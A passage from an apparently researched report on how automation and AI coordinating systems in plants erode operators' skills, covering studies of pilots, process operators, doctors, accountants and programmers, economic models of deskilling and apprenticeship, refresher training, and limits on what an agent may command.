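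Knowledge of the automation can fade too. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared eight pilots who were still flying with eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight who had been away for 12 to 24 months. The pilots' knowledge of how the flight computer and the autopilot work together seemed more likely to fade than their knowledge of basic flight principles. Their knowledge of particular places, such as the terrain around Phoenix, did not appear to fade. Their ability to collect and combine information and to make estimates seemed to decline more than their ability to plan.

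These results are tentative because the groups were small and the analysis was largely qualitative. Half of all the pilots had trouble programming a holding pattern, and those who had been away were no more likely to struggle than the others, so time away cannot explain every gap in skill. Still, plant managers should not assume that operators who learned a coordinating system's settings and permissions in a course will remember them a year later if they rarely use them.

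### Two weeks on a simulated debutanizer

The most direct evidence of skill loss in industrial process control is a study by James Henry at Lamar University in Texas. The Center for Operator Performance commissioned the study. Emerson, which supplies control systems, describes the centre as a consortium of operating companies and vendors. The public account of the study is an interview with Dave Strobhar, the centre's founder, in Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023).

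The industry had suspected for at least a decade that advanced process control (APC) left operators out of practice. Some companies were already switching it off for a week at a time, but nobody had measured the effect. Henry trained engineering students for about three weeks to run a debutanizer, a distillation column that separates butane and lighter components from a heavier liquid such as petrol. The students worked on a distributed control system until their performance was steady. Henry then split them up to work with APC on for different lengths of time.

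After one week with APC on, the students had lost about 10% of their skill. After two weeks, their accuracy had fallen from about 60% to about 30%. Students who spent three to six weeks with APC on did no worse than those who spent two.

The timing is odd because people usually forget fastest at the beginning. If the 10% means a tenth of the original level, accuracy fell by about six percentage points in the first week and 24 in the second, then stopped falling. There may be a real threshold, but such a pattern could also arise by chance in small groups. Strobhar did not give the number of students, the spread of their scores or the way Henry measured accuracy, so the exact shape of the decline doesn't deserve much weight.

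Strobhar also did not mention a group that stayed away from the simulator altogether. Such a group would show whether watching APC helps preserve skill. If its students also lost half their accuracy after two weeks, the cause would be lack of practice, and supervising APC would have preserved no more skill than staying at home.

Studies of students can show that a newly learned control skill may disappear quickly, but they are less useful for predicting how fast an experienced operator will lose it. Strobhar expects different numbers for operators but a similar pattern, because in other studies operators performed better than students but showed the same tendencies. However, Henry's students had practised for only three weeks and were right only about 60% of the time. A review of research on skill retention (MITRE, 2021) describes an older study that tested people up to two years after training.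 They retained the task extremely well until after the fourteenth month, and the study concluded that retention depended on their initial proficiency. By that reasoning, an operator with ten years of manual experience should lose skill more slowly than Henry's students did.

The comparison fits new operators better, because someone who trains for a few weeks and then works on a unit that always runs under APC is in much the same position as the students. Control Global's *Vestiges of 'The Right Stuff'* (2023), a column by John Rezabek, reports that a few people in the refining industry found their staff noticeably less adept at running crude-oil towers when APC was offline. The younger operators had never worked without it. The column gives no measurements and doesn't separate skills the older staff lost from skills the younger staff never had.

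An operator once told Strobhar, "APC makes good operators better and bad operators worse." The study did not compare good operators with bad ones, so it cannot confirm this. One possible explanation is that experienced operators use the time APC frees up to study the process, while inexperienced ones miss the practice they need.

### Whether experts lose skill too

A comparison from medicine involves doctors who were experts before AI arrived. During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced such software in late 2021. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

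After introducing the AI, the centres used it in some examinations and not in others. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients examined without AI in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it in the three months after. This is a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Skill decay is one explanation, though three months would be a short time for such experienced doctors to lose skill. In the 734 examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also lower than before the AI arrived, so something else may have changed at the centres. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The centres also didn't assign patients to AI at random, so the patients examined without it may have differed from the earlier ones.

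The doctors could also have kept their ability but searched less carefully because they were used to software that pointed things out. In that case, they might recover as soon as they changed how they worked. An operator who no longer looks at the raw readings could have a similar problem. A simulator test might not reveal it, because people tend to pay attention when they know they are being tested.

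### A loss that stayed hidden

In many workplaces, nobody notices a lost skill while the software is running. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish IT services company with almost 1,000 employees that discovered such a loss when it removed its software. For over a decade, the company's accountants had used a specialised program to calculate depreciation, the gradual loss in value of equipment and other assets. Finnish rules allow a company to record different amounts of depreciation in its accounts and its tax returns, and the difference can build up for years if nobody adjusts for it. The program calculated both amounts and filled in the tax forms.

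In 2015, the company replaced the old program with a general accounting system that had much less automation. Months later, the figures in the balance sheet did not match. For at least a year, nobody had allocated the differences in depreciation to the assets. The old program had always done this, and the accountants had not known that the step existed. They therefore did not ask for it when they told management which features they wanted in the new system, and somebody left it out as a "luxury feature".

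A coordinating system could hide steps in the same way. In the milling hall, it might learn to leave a gap between two kinds of job so that one machine could cool down, without anyone writing this into a procedure. An operator who took over would run the jobs back to back because they had never learned about the gap, rather than because they had forgotten it.

The company's management could name only two employees who had used both systems, both of them accountants. Those two led the researchers to a third, their manager. One accountant had lost the skill of doing the calculations by hand. The other had never done this work before the program arrived, so she had no skill to lose. Tax rules had also changed over the years, and the vendor had updated the program each time. The accountants attended seminars about the changes but felt that these concerned the software more than them. Even someone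 who remembered the old method perfectly might therefore have got the new forms wrong. A plant also changes when engineers replace a pump or alter a recipe, so an operator who remembers the old procedure well can still make a mistake.

The accountants recovered by studying the rules, copying the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet and comparing their results with the old program's historical data. They also wrote manuals together, took courses and bought advice from the old vendor. An accounting department can usually find time for this, but a crew dealing with an overheating reactor would not have time to work out what the software used to do.

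Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, used the case to develop a general explanation of skill loss. As people rely more on the software, they and their managers become complacent. They then pay less attention to what the software is doing, put less effort into maintaining their own skills and check the results less carefully. Their skills decline, but staff and managers don't notice because the results are still good. People who understand less have more reason to rely on the software, so the cycle continues.

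The explanation is plausible, and the researchers asked professional accountants whether it matched their experience. But it comes from one company where nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after, and the description of what they lost is based mainly on interviews with three people. The case is strong evidence that an organisation can depend on steps it doesn't know about, but weaker evidence of how quickly individuals forget.

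### Skills that people never acquire

The accountant who had never learned the manual method told the researchers that people do not fully understand things that are already automated. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study of programmers, another comparison from outside industry. They asked whether people who use AI for an unfamiliar task still learn what they would need to supervise the AI.

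Anthropic, the AI company where the study took place, says the 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers. All had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone wrote two features with Trio and then took a quiz. According to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, half had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o and the other half had only documentation and web search.

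The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person with AI did worse than about three-quarters of those without it. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The median time was about 19.5 minutes with AI and 23 minutes without, but this difference was not statistically significant.

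The debugging result is the most worrying for coordinating systems, because the people who supervise them also have to find errors. A new control engineer who always had an agent write the PLC code might similarly finish every assignment and still be unable to find out why a pump will not start.

Participants who asked the AI follow-up questions or requested explanations showed stronger mastery than those who only had it produce code. But the participants chose how to use it, so curiosity may explain both why some engineers asked more questions and why they learned more. The quiz came straight after a short task, and the assistant was an older model that answered questions in a chat. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what happens over a year of work with a capable agent.

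*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a later experiment, found a similar effect and quizzed students a second time after a delay. The 29 students with AI scored 89% on a set of programming tasks, and the 26 without it scored 69%. The students without AI did better on both quizzes about the content. At the later quiz, 41% of the AI group could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. People may remember less of a program they did not write themselves simply because they spent less time on it. On one task, the students without AI worked for 11.4 minutes on average and those with AI for 5.9.

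According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled studies repeatedly find that AI improves people's immediate performance but leaves their later performance without it unchanged or worse, and that the outcome depends heavily on how they interact with the AI. The paper does not conclude that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Nobody can yet tell whether it is, because companies collect plenty of data on how their staff use AI but very little on what the staff can do without it.

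### When losing a skill does no harm

People have always stopped practising skills that a tool made unnecessary. Drivers of automatic cars don't need to know how to change gear, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues see no problem in losing obsolete skills. Maintaining such skills would take time that people could spend learning something more useful. The researchers object only when people remain accountable for a task they no longer understand well enough to deal with a failure.

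Even the accounting case partly supports this argument. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered the old software highly beneficial and thought his team's own complacency had caught it off guard. If the company had kept the program and it had kept working, the accountants could have gone on knowing very little about depreciation without any visible harm.

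One way to judge whether a plant skill is obsolete is to ask what happens if the automation fails and nobody has that skill. Strobhar told Chemical Processing that some batch plants, which make a product in separate lots, have automation so complex that their operators can no longer run the process by hand. These companies accept that production stops when the automation does. Strobhar thought this was probably not an option for large continuous processes. The milling hall could let its mills stop too, because a half-finished metal part can wait until the next day. This would be riskier for the oven, because someone has to get the painted parts out before they scorch.

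Operators may need some skills to judge the automation's work as well as to run the plant themselves. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of programmers, respondents said they broke problems into parts themselves less often when they used AI. The researchers don't know whether this matters, because it is unclear whether people need that skill to direct an AI. A coordinating system also chooses sub-tasks, so the same question applies to its operators.

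Whether an operator needs to be able to write a plan to deal with an agent's error probably depends on the kind of error. If the Stuttgart manager agent had left out the nameplate inspection step, an operator with a checklist could have spotted the omission without that skill. But to get the Siemens orchestrator out of its loop between assembly and inspection, an operator would have needed to find another way to divide the work.

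The pilots' navigation errors raise the same issue. The pilots mostly remembered how to use radio beacons, an old method that an airline might reasonably decide its pilots seldom need. They made their worst errors in keeping track of where they were and what came next, which they must be able to do with any equipment.

### What a coordinating system makes rare

Suppose breakdowns in the milling hall force operators to rearrange the jobs about 100 times a year, and five operators share the shifts. Each operator gets about 20 chances a year to practise. If a coordinating system handles nine out of ten of these breakdowns, each operator gets only about two, probably the difficult ones. If the system itself fails once every two years, each operator will have to run the whole hall without it about once in ten years.

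Some skills become rarer than others, and a few become more common.

| Skill or knowledge | How often operators would use it | When they would still need it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs and rearranging them after a breakdown | Rarely | When the system fails or has false information about a machine |
| Finding the cause of a fault | Less often, and mostly for difficult faults | When the system gives the wrong cause or none |
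| Starting and running a machine by hand | Rarely, except during repairs | In a takeover |
| Knowing where every job and part is | Only if they make a point of following the work | In a takeover |
| Knowing the condition of each machine | Daily, if they still walk past the machines | When the system's description of a machine is wrong |
| Judging a proposed plan or change | More often than before | At every approval or veto |
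| Understanding the system's goals and permissions | Whenever they correct it | When it does something unexpected |

Operators can lose the skill of starting a machine when improved equipment rarely stops. In Chemical Processing's *Next Generation of Operators Need Different Training*, a speaker describes operators who used to restart a compressor every day because it kept tripping. Once it had run for a year without a trip, they had lost the skill. With a coordinating system that prevents most stoppages, operators would lose this skill for many machines at once, and they might need to restart all of them on the same day.

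Even if engineers wrote fewer control programs, somebody would still have to read the PLC code when a robot did not respond to commands. An engineer who used to write such code might be slow at first, but one who had always left it to an agent might not know where to begin.

Strobhar expects operators to need judgement more than before. He writes in *Tasks to Activities* that they cannot blindly follow instructions and must be able to object to a bad idea. In the milling hall, today's operators learned to recognise a bad assignment by making assignments themselves, sometimes badly, and dealing with the late orders that followed. A newcomer who only approves the system's assignments would use this judgement every day but have far fewer chances to develop it.

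## Whether the jobs themselves need less skill

A newcomer's lack of practice matters only if the job still requires the skill. Job deskilling is a fall in the skill a job requires, regardless of how skilled its current holders are. When a newspaper bought a machine that set type from punched tape, a compositor kept the skill he had spent years learning, but his job now required far less of it. The opposite can happen on a distillation column under APC. The operator gets out of practice, but the job requires as much manual skill as before because somebody has to run the column when the software is off.

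A coordinating system could raise or lower the skill an operator needs. If it handles ordinary breakdowns and calls the operator only for unusual ones, the job becomes harder. If it also handles the unusual ones and tells the operator which part to load, almost anyone could do the job after a short introduction.

### Braverman's argument and the replies to it

The best-known argument that deskilling happens comes from Harry Braverman, a former metalworker, in his 1974 book *Labor and Monopoly Capital*. A craft worker both plans a job and carries it out, so the employer depends on what the worker knows. Braverman argued that managers use technology to separate the two, moving the planning to an office and leaving people on the shop floor to follow instructions that take little training. The economist David Kunst, in the column *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers*, quotes Braverman's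 claim that capitalist production "systematically destroys all-around skills where they exist".

One motive for splitting up skilled jobs is to cut labour costs. Suppose a craft worker earns €30 an hour, but only a quarter of the work needs craft skill. If people on €18 an hour do the rest, the average cost falls to 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 18 = €21 an hour, even if nobody works any faster. Another motive is control, since a manager can easily replace someone who only follows instructions.

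When a tool breaks in the milling hall, someone has to plan where to send the job, and under conventional control the operator does this. Braverman's argument predicts that a company with a coordinating system would leave the operator only to load parts. Engineers would take over some of the planning, because they write the system's goals and permissions. The software would do much of the rest, whereas Braverman's planning office employed people for this work.

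Many economists reply that technology takes over simple work and leaves the difficult work to people, so jobs on the whole need more skill. Others find polarisation, in which demand falls for medium-skilled workers and rises for both the least and the most skilled. Katz and Margo found this pattern in American manufacturing in the 19th century, when factories needed fewer artisans but more labourers, machine operators and office staff. For workers without a degree, polarisation can look much like Braverman's account. According to David Autor, almost all the occupational change among Americans without a college education between 1970 and 2016 was from the middle towards the bottom.

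Another reply is that technology alone doesn't determine how much skill a job needs, because managers can divide the work around the same machine in different ways. Testing this requires studying individual workplaces closely.

### Ten firms in Germany

Baethge-Kinsky (2020), in *Digitized Industrial Work*, reports on ten German companies in the car, machinery, electrical and chemical industries that had introduced new digital systems. Researchers observed the work and interviewed 55 company experts and 40 employees, nearly all in 2017. They found a moderate tendency towards upgrading, but no general trend towards more skill, less skill or entirely different skills. People who ran automated lines kept their old tasks but divided their time differently among them. They still had to understand the process and the machinery, and also needed some knowledge of software because more of the faults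 were in the programs.

One machinery company was a clear case of deskilling. Lights showed assemblers which part to fit, and the system checked their work almost continuously. "You can actually stop thinking when you're working," one of them said. Another boxed a batch of finished units with one missing and insisted that the batch was complete because the computer had reported no problem. A car-parts supplier had a similar guidance system, but each assembly took 20 to 30 minutes and the checks were far apart, so workers had more room to act on their own. After the researchers presented their findings, the machinery company's managers began to discuss whether the control was too rigid.

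How much operators needed to know also depended on who maintained the equipment. At two chemical plants, one of them newly equipped with APC, operators needed only basic knowledge of the equipment because a separate department maintained it. At an electrical company, the people running an automated assembly line also maintained it, so they had to know much more.

Two other machinery companies came closest to automatic coordination, although they used conventional software. At one, an order placed online started the planning and reached the control system of the production cells within 15 minutes. The general manager of the other expected to need one person to define the processes and prepare the fixtures, and said that "for everything else I don't need any skilled worker."

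The jobs did not need less skill. The automatically generated machining programs were reliable but slow, and skilled workers still had to improve them, especially for large batches. Both companies had tried semiskilled workers, who repeatedly faced tasks beyond their abilities, and then corrected the mistake through training or by changing who did the work.

These cases are good evidence that managers can misjudge how much skill a job needs, but weaker evidence about AI in 2026, because the plans failed partly due to the software's limits. Baethge-Kinsky writes that managers often left decisions to employees after the technology's imperfections became apparent. A system that also produced fast machining programs would remove one reason for keeping the skilled workers. The companies were also in a country where many production workers complete a three-year apprenticeship, and managers used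 to such workers may be slower to do without them.

### What happened to craft wages

Over a longer period, the market value of production workers' skills has fallen. The paper behind Kunst's column, *Deskilling among Manufacturing Production Workers* (Kunst, 2020), combines wages from 169 countries between 1953 and 2008 with employment data from 146 countries between 1960 and 2016. It compares craft workers, who understand the materials, the tools and every stage of production, with machine operators and labourers. In a weaving mill, for example, a loom fixer is a craft worker who sets up and repairs the looms, while a weaver is a machine operator who tends them and reports faults.

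In the 86 countries that Kunst could follow throughout, craft workers earned about 37% more than other production workers in the 1950s and about 9% more in the 2000s. (The paper gives these gaps as 31.8 and 8.3 log points; e^0.318 is about 1.37.) Loom fixers' wage advantage over weavers shrank from about 27% to 2%. Compositors went from earning more than printing press operators to earning slightly less.

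Craft workers' wages and employment both fell, which points to falling demand for them. If a surplus of craft workers had pushed down their wages, employers would have hired more of them. In 44 countries, the average number of craft workers for each other production worker dropped from 4.9 to 1.4 between the mid-1970s and about 2009. Kunst also found that the declines accompanied greater use of machinery per worker, and saw little sign that other production workers had gained comparable skills. New tasks that needed skill seem to have gone mostly to white-collar staff.

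Wages are an imperfect measure of skill because they also depend on unions, minimum wages and how easily an employer can move production elsewhere. A decline in craft work also does not mean that the average factory job needs less skill. In a companion paper on countries that lost industry at an early stage of development, Kunst found that the jobs that disappeared were among the least skilled.

The German study and the wage data can both be right. If a factory replaces eight of its ten toolmakers with machines and the other two learn to program the machines, a researcher studying those two would find that their jobs now need more skill, but the factory would still add to the decline of craft work in the wage and employment data. Kunst also found that the craft premium fell about half as much in rich countries as in poorer ones, so one would expect less deskilling in Germany than in poorer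 countries. This evidence suggests that Braverman was largely right about what happened to craft work but wrong about some of the jobs that remained.

### Who solves the common problems

Luis Garicano's theory of knowledge hierarchies, published in 2000, can help predict how a coordinating system might change these jobs. In this theory, experts have little time, so less knowledgeable workers solve the common problems and pass up only those they cannot solve. A company can then use a few experts across many jobs without using their time on routine problems.

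Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to this theory. In their model, problems range from easy to hard, and anyone who can solve a hard one can also solve all the easier ones. The number of workers that one expert can support is

n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

Here z is the share of problems that a worker can solve alone, and h is the expert's time per question as a fraction of the worker's time per problem. Suppose every operator in a large factory faces one problem an hour and can solve 60% of them, and an expert spends 15 minutes on each question. Then n = 1 / (0.25 × 0.4) = 10, so one expert can support ten operators, who together refer four questions an hour and fill the expert's time.

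The table compares that team with three arrangements that AI could bring about.

| First level | Who takes the hard problems | Problems an hour | Solved at first level | Passed up | Solved after passing up | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 operators | Expert able to solve 95% | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| 20 AI agents able to solve 80% | The same expert | 20 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 19 |
| 10 operators | Former operator able to solve 85% | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
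| 10 operators | AI able to solve 90% | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 9 |

When AI agents handle the common problems, the same expert supports twice as many jobs. The expert's work gets harder, because every question now comes from the hardest fifth of all problems, and the expert fails to answer one in four instead of one in eight. The ten operators may keep working elsewhere, but because the best experts now work with the AI, a promoted operator who knows less helps them, and they solve fewer problems than before. In the model, this kind of AI moves some people from routine work into problem-solving. The least knowledgeable workers lose income unless the AI is good enough, while the most knowledgeable gain.

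If the AI knows as much as the experts did, it can solve the hard problems itself, and some former experts move down into routine work. An operator's knowledge also matters much less. Working alone, someone who can solve 60% of the problems produces three times as much as someone who can solve 20%. With the AI's help, both get 90% solved. The less skilled person asks the AI more questions, so if the company pays for the AI's time, wages in the economic model are 0.81 solved problems an hour for the more skilled person and 0.72 for the less skilled one.

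The gap disappears if the AI can advise but cannot do production work. Ide and Talamàs assume that there is more computing power than people can use for advice, so an AI that only advises costs nothing to consult. Both operators then earn 0.9. The job needs less skill but pays the less skilled person better, which is another reason not to treat wages as a direct measure of skill. But total output is lower than with an AI that can also do the work, and the most knowledgeable people earn less.

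A company that limits its coordinating system to recommendations may therefore affect pay as well as safety. But the model fits a factory only loosely. In the model, experts wait for questions, whereas a coordinating system assigns tasks, which leaves the operator even less to decide. Ide and Talamàs also assume there is always more work to do, so nobody becomes unemployed. In a version where AI capacity exceeds the available work, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI loses their job. A milling hall with a fixed number of orders could be closer to that version.

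The model also ranks people and AI on a single scale of knowledge. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and allows each problem to require two kinds of knowledge. A person and an AI can then solve problems together that neither could solve alone. In the milling hall, the operator knows about the slipping clamp and the coordinating system has every delivery date, so choosing the right machine requires both. An operator with local knowledge could remain valuable even if the AI were better at planning.

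### Who becomes the expert

The second row of the table doesn't show where the next expert will come from. The present one may have spent years as one of the ten operators, solving common problems and learning from the answers to the rest. After the AI agents replace those operators, the work still needs an expert, but people can no longer become one by working as an operator.

Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* cites the economist Gary Becker's reasoning that firms won't pay to teach skills that workers can take to another employer. Beginners usually can't afford to pay for the training either, so they have traditionally done routine work for less than it is worth while they learn. If AI does that work almost for free, beginners can no longer fund their training this way.

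In *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025), whether such training survives depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI. If it is below e, seniors have less knowledge to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end the career.

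Suppose that AI alone does work worth €20 an hour and a fully trained engineer using it produces €60. The ratio is 3, so training remains worthwhile. If AI improves until it produces €30 alone and the engineer produces €75 with it, the ratio falls to 2.5 and training is no longer guaranteed to be worthwhile, even though the engineer produces more. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes this as a race between a rising floor, which is what AI produces alone, and a rising ceiling, which is what a trained worker produces with it. In it, Rayo suggests that education could help by bringing beginners above the floor before they start work, mainly by teaching general principles that help them direct AI and judge its output.

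Training can suffer even if companies hire as many beginners as before. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which beginners learn by working beside an expert and eventually become as good as that expert. Suppose the best expert in an industry used to need ten beginners and, with automation, now needs five. The other five find work with weaker experts, so employment is unchanged and output rises at first. But the next generation has five fewer people with the best expert's skills, which leaves fewer people to teach those skills to later generations. The effect reverses if automation saves the best experts so much time that they take on more projects and more beginners. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits a loss of skill better than a gain.

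Both models assume that people need to work with experts to learn what experts know. The German study supports this for industry. One system regulator at a chemical plant had worked in production for ten years before studying chemical engineering, and said that engineers without such experience sometimes missed the crux of a problem. Baethge-Kinsky also found that opportunities to learn on the job were shrinking. Processes had become more stable, and enclosed equipment gave people less to see, hear and smell. At one machinery company, the programming software had learned to imitate experienced workers' corrections, so there were fewer and fewer left to make. New workers there would therefore get less practice in making them.

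A company might accept this, hoping that AI will handle the exceptions by the time its experts retire. AI is improving fast enough that this could happen in some plants. If it doesn't, the company cannot quickly train new experts, since a German apprenticeship alone takes about three years and the regulator's experience took ten.

### Hiring and apprenticeships in 2025 and 2026

Recent employment figures do not yet show whether this is happening in industry. Ide cites several studies in which junior workers fared worse than senior ones in occupations more exposed to AI. Ide and Talamàs mention a study of online job advertisements which found that, after the release of ChatGPT, there were fewer for entry-level office jobs and more for executives. Office jobs are a poor guide to work in a milling hall, because people there still have to clamp the parts by hand.

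The number of training places in Germany is falling. The federal employment agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit) reports in *Ausbildungsmarktbilanz 2025/26* (2026) that companies registered 453,000 between October 2025 and September 2026, 31,000 fewer than a year earlier. Only 40% of registered applicants had started an apprenticeship by the end of September, the lowest share since reunification. New contracts for 2026 fell by 3.5% to 459,459, according to dpa-AFX's *Ausbildungsmarkt rückläufig* (2026). These figures cover all sectors, and the agency blames the weak economy and mismatches between applicants and places. In Bavaria's metal and electrical industry, ntv's *Deutlich weniger neue Ausbildungsverträge in Metallindustrie* (2026) links a clear drop in new contracts to the industry's own crisis.

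In England, apprenticeship starts in all sectors rose by 8.7% to 308,770 between August 2025 and April 2026, according to *Apprenticeships offer employers a route to developing scarce skills* (Salvador, 2026). Companies in both countries can buy the same AI, so the contrast suggests that business conditions and government policy have influenced these totals more than AI has so far. AI could still have had a small effect in particular occupations that the totals don't show.

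The British government already offers the kind of subsidy that might keep training worthwhile if beginners' routine work lost its value. UK Parliament's *Manufacturing Industries* (2026), a written answer from the government, lists a £2,000 payment in England for smaller employers that hire an apprentice aged 16 to 24, and full funding of training for eligible apprentices under 25. Government and industry are aiming for 45,000 engineering and manufacturing apprenticeships a year from 2030, according to Business Quarter's *Britain targets 45,000 annual manufacturing apprenticeships* (2026). An apprentice who spends three years approving a coordinating system's assignments would count toward that target as much as one who learns to make them.

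## Keeping people able to intervene, and what it costs

Whether a plant needs people who can assign the work themselves depends on what happens when the coordinating system fails. A company can keep its operators able to take over by having them practise the work the system normally does. It can also design the plant so that a failure hurts nobody and does little damage even if no one takes over. Many plants will need some of both. A plant that relies on operators to take over is dangerous if they never practise doing so.

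### When a plant can manage without a takeover

Nobody has to take over after a fault if the plant can reach a safe state by itself and stay there until someone repairs it, and if the company can afford to stop production. A milling machine meets both conditions. Some batch plants now have to stop because their operators can no longer run the process by hand, as Strobhar described. But stopping the controls doesn't always stop the process. A batch reactor halfway through a reaction that gives off heat still needs cooling, which must work without the coordinating system or a skilled operator.

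Large continuous processes are harder to stop. Every shutdown leads to a restart, which calls on skills that operators seldom use. The tower at Texas City overflowed during a restart. Shutting down such a plant at every fault in the coordinating system might only replace one hazard with another. Water and power utilities cannot stop for long without harming their customers, but many organisations would also struggle to carry on by hand. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

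Relying on people to take over is feasible only if those on shift can do the work in the time they have. One operator could not attend to 30 stopped machines at once, however much they had practised.

### Practice on the plant and in simulators

The most direct way to preserve a skill is to use it. Some companies train operators by running weeks with APC switched off, but Strobhar told Chemical Processing that this is very expensive because the plant loses whatever the software would have earned. He thought one hour of manual operation in a shift might work better, though he had no data on how often operators need the practice. The students at Lamar University lost much of their skill within two weeks. If operators lose theirs even half as fast, a manual week every six months would leave them out of practice for most of the year.

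In the milling hall, the operator could assign the jobs for an hour while the coordinating system kept planning in the background without sending commands. Comparing the two plans afterwards might reveal a weakness in either. Some of these hours should start without notice, at a safe moment, because in a real takeover the operator starts without up-to-date knowledge of the hall. Some should also fall in busy periods, because an hour without breakdowns does little to prepare the operator for handling one.

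Operators can't practise handling dangerous events on a running plant, but they can do so repeatedly in a simulator while automatic control keeps the plant earning money. The simulator need not look exactly like the control room. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022), a review of 58 studies, found that physical resemblance matters less for retaining complex skills than whether the exercise makes people think as they would at work. For the milling hall, a screen that replays last month's breakdowns might be enough.

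Short decision exercises would be cheaper. During a quiet spell, the screen might describe an imaginary breakdown, give the operator two minutes to reassign the jobs, and then show what the coordinating system would have done. In 2023, Strobhar's Center for Operator Performance was planning to test a similar idea by sending operators videos or challenging questions while APC was running. It also planned to test simulators and better APC screens, because it had found that the existing screens suited engineers more than operators.

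### What refresher training achieves

*Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) compared three kinds of refresher in experiments with 240 students, all novices. Each student spent two hours learning to start up a simulated plant that separates waste water into fresh water and gas. The start-up had 13 basic steps, such as opening a valve, waiting until a tank held 200 litres and then opening the next valve. Students had three or four minutes to complete it.

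A week later, one group practised the start-up four times with the manual. Another took a skill test, in which they read that a small town's water supply depended on the start-up and then had one attempt at it. A third group did "symbolic rehearsal", working through the steps on a computer without running the plant, for example by putting them in order or finding errors in a sequence. The remaining students had no refresher. After another week, everyone started up the plant again without help.

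The experiment used three versions of the task, each with 80 students. In one, the order of the steps was fixed. In another, the last steps depended on which of two temperature conditions occurred. In the third, the parallel version, students also had to watch a tank and carry out a second procedure when the tank's level required it. The table shows the average share of possible mistakes that students made in the final start-up.

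| Task | Practice | Skill test | Symbolic rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Steps depend on conditions | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Two procedures in parallel | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

Across the three tasks, students with a refresher made significantly fewer mistakes than those without one, and practice worked better than the skill test. On the fixed task, the students without a refresher had made only 11% of the possible mistakes at the end of training, but two weeks later they had lost much of what they had learned.

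The results were weakest on the task with conditions, where the three refreshers together were not significantly better than none. However, students who had practised made far fewer mistakes than those who had taken the test. The symbolic rehearsal group produced an average of 351 litres of purified gas after training but less than one litre in the final start-up. They had gone over the steps a week earlier but could not carry them out in time. Decision exercises may therefore help operators judge a plan without preparing them to start a machine.

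Frank and Kluge still suggest that a skill test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, but by their own description both sessions lasted about 30 minutes. The comparison also wasn't quite fair to the test, because the practice group ran the start-up four times and the test group once. The more important limitation for plants is that the final task was the same start-up the students had learned, whereas an operator who takes over from a coordinating system may face a fault that nobody has rehearsed.

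The 2022 review includes some evidence that people who have learned how the parts of a system affect one another can apply their skills to new problems. In one study, videos of good and bad performance helped people in a new situation but did not slow the loss of skill. The review suggests that beginners should drill the basic steps before they study how the system fits together. Overall, it found that any refresher is better than none, though no refresher prevents skill loss completely. The gap without practice averaged 17 weeks across the experiments it covers, and the longest was three years.

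Teams can also lose the ability to coordinate, even if their members keep their individual skills. In one study in the review, teams performed best after a break if their trainers had deliberately disrupted their usual ways of working together. A milling hall could do the same with a drill in which the day shift has to finish a plan the night shift started.

*What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, 2025) reports that refresher training is mandatory in aviation, nuclear power and shipping, but that the chemical industry has no comparable standard. The researchers tested two short formats in the industry. Virtual-reality emergency training for 24 trainee technicians led to fewer errors and faster responses. A game-like teamwork exercise for 45 people, held on the job over three sessions, also showed promise. Both studies were small, but they took place under working conditions,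 so they usefully complement the student experiments.

### Limits on what an agent may command

A company that doesn't want safety to depend on a person taking over has to restrict what the coordinating system can do. Conventional software between that system and the controllers can reject any command that is not on a permitted list or whose value is out of range. It can also limit how fast a value changes. For example, the system might be allowed to raise an oven's temperature by five degrees, but not to do so twelve times in an hour.

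Limits on single commands can miss dangerous combinations. Opening the oven door and sending in a robot may each be harmless alone, but together they are dangerous if the robot arrives while the door is closing. Engineers therefore need interlocks that check the state of the equipment. Even these can't catch a permitted command that is a bad choice, such as moving an urgent order to the mill with the slipping clamp.

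Tight limits also have a drawback, because the agent has to ask for approval more often. A company can loosen them for actions that are easy to reverse, such as routing robots.

### Trying a change in simulation first

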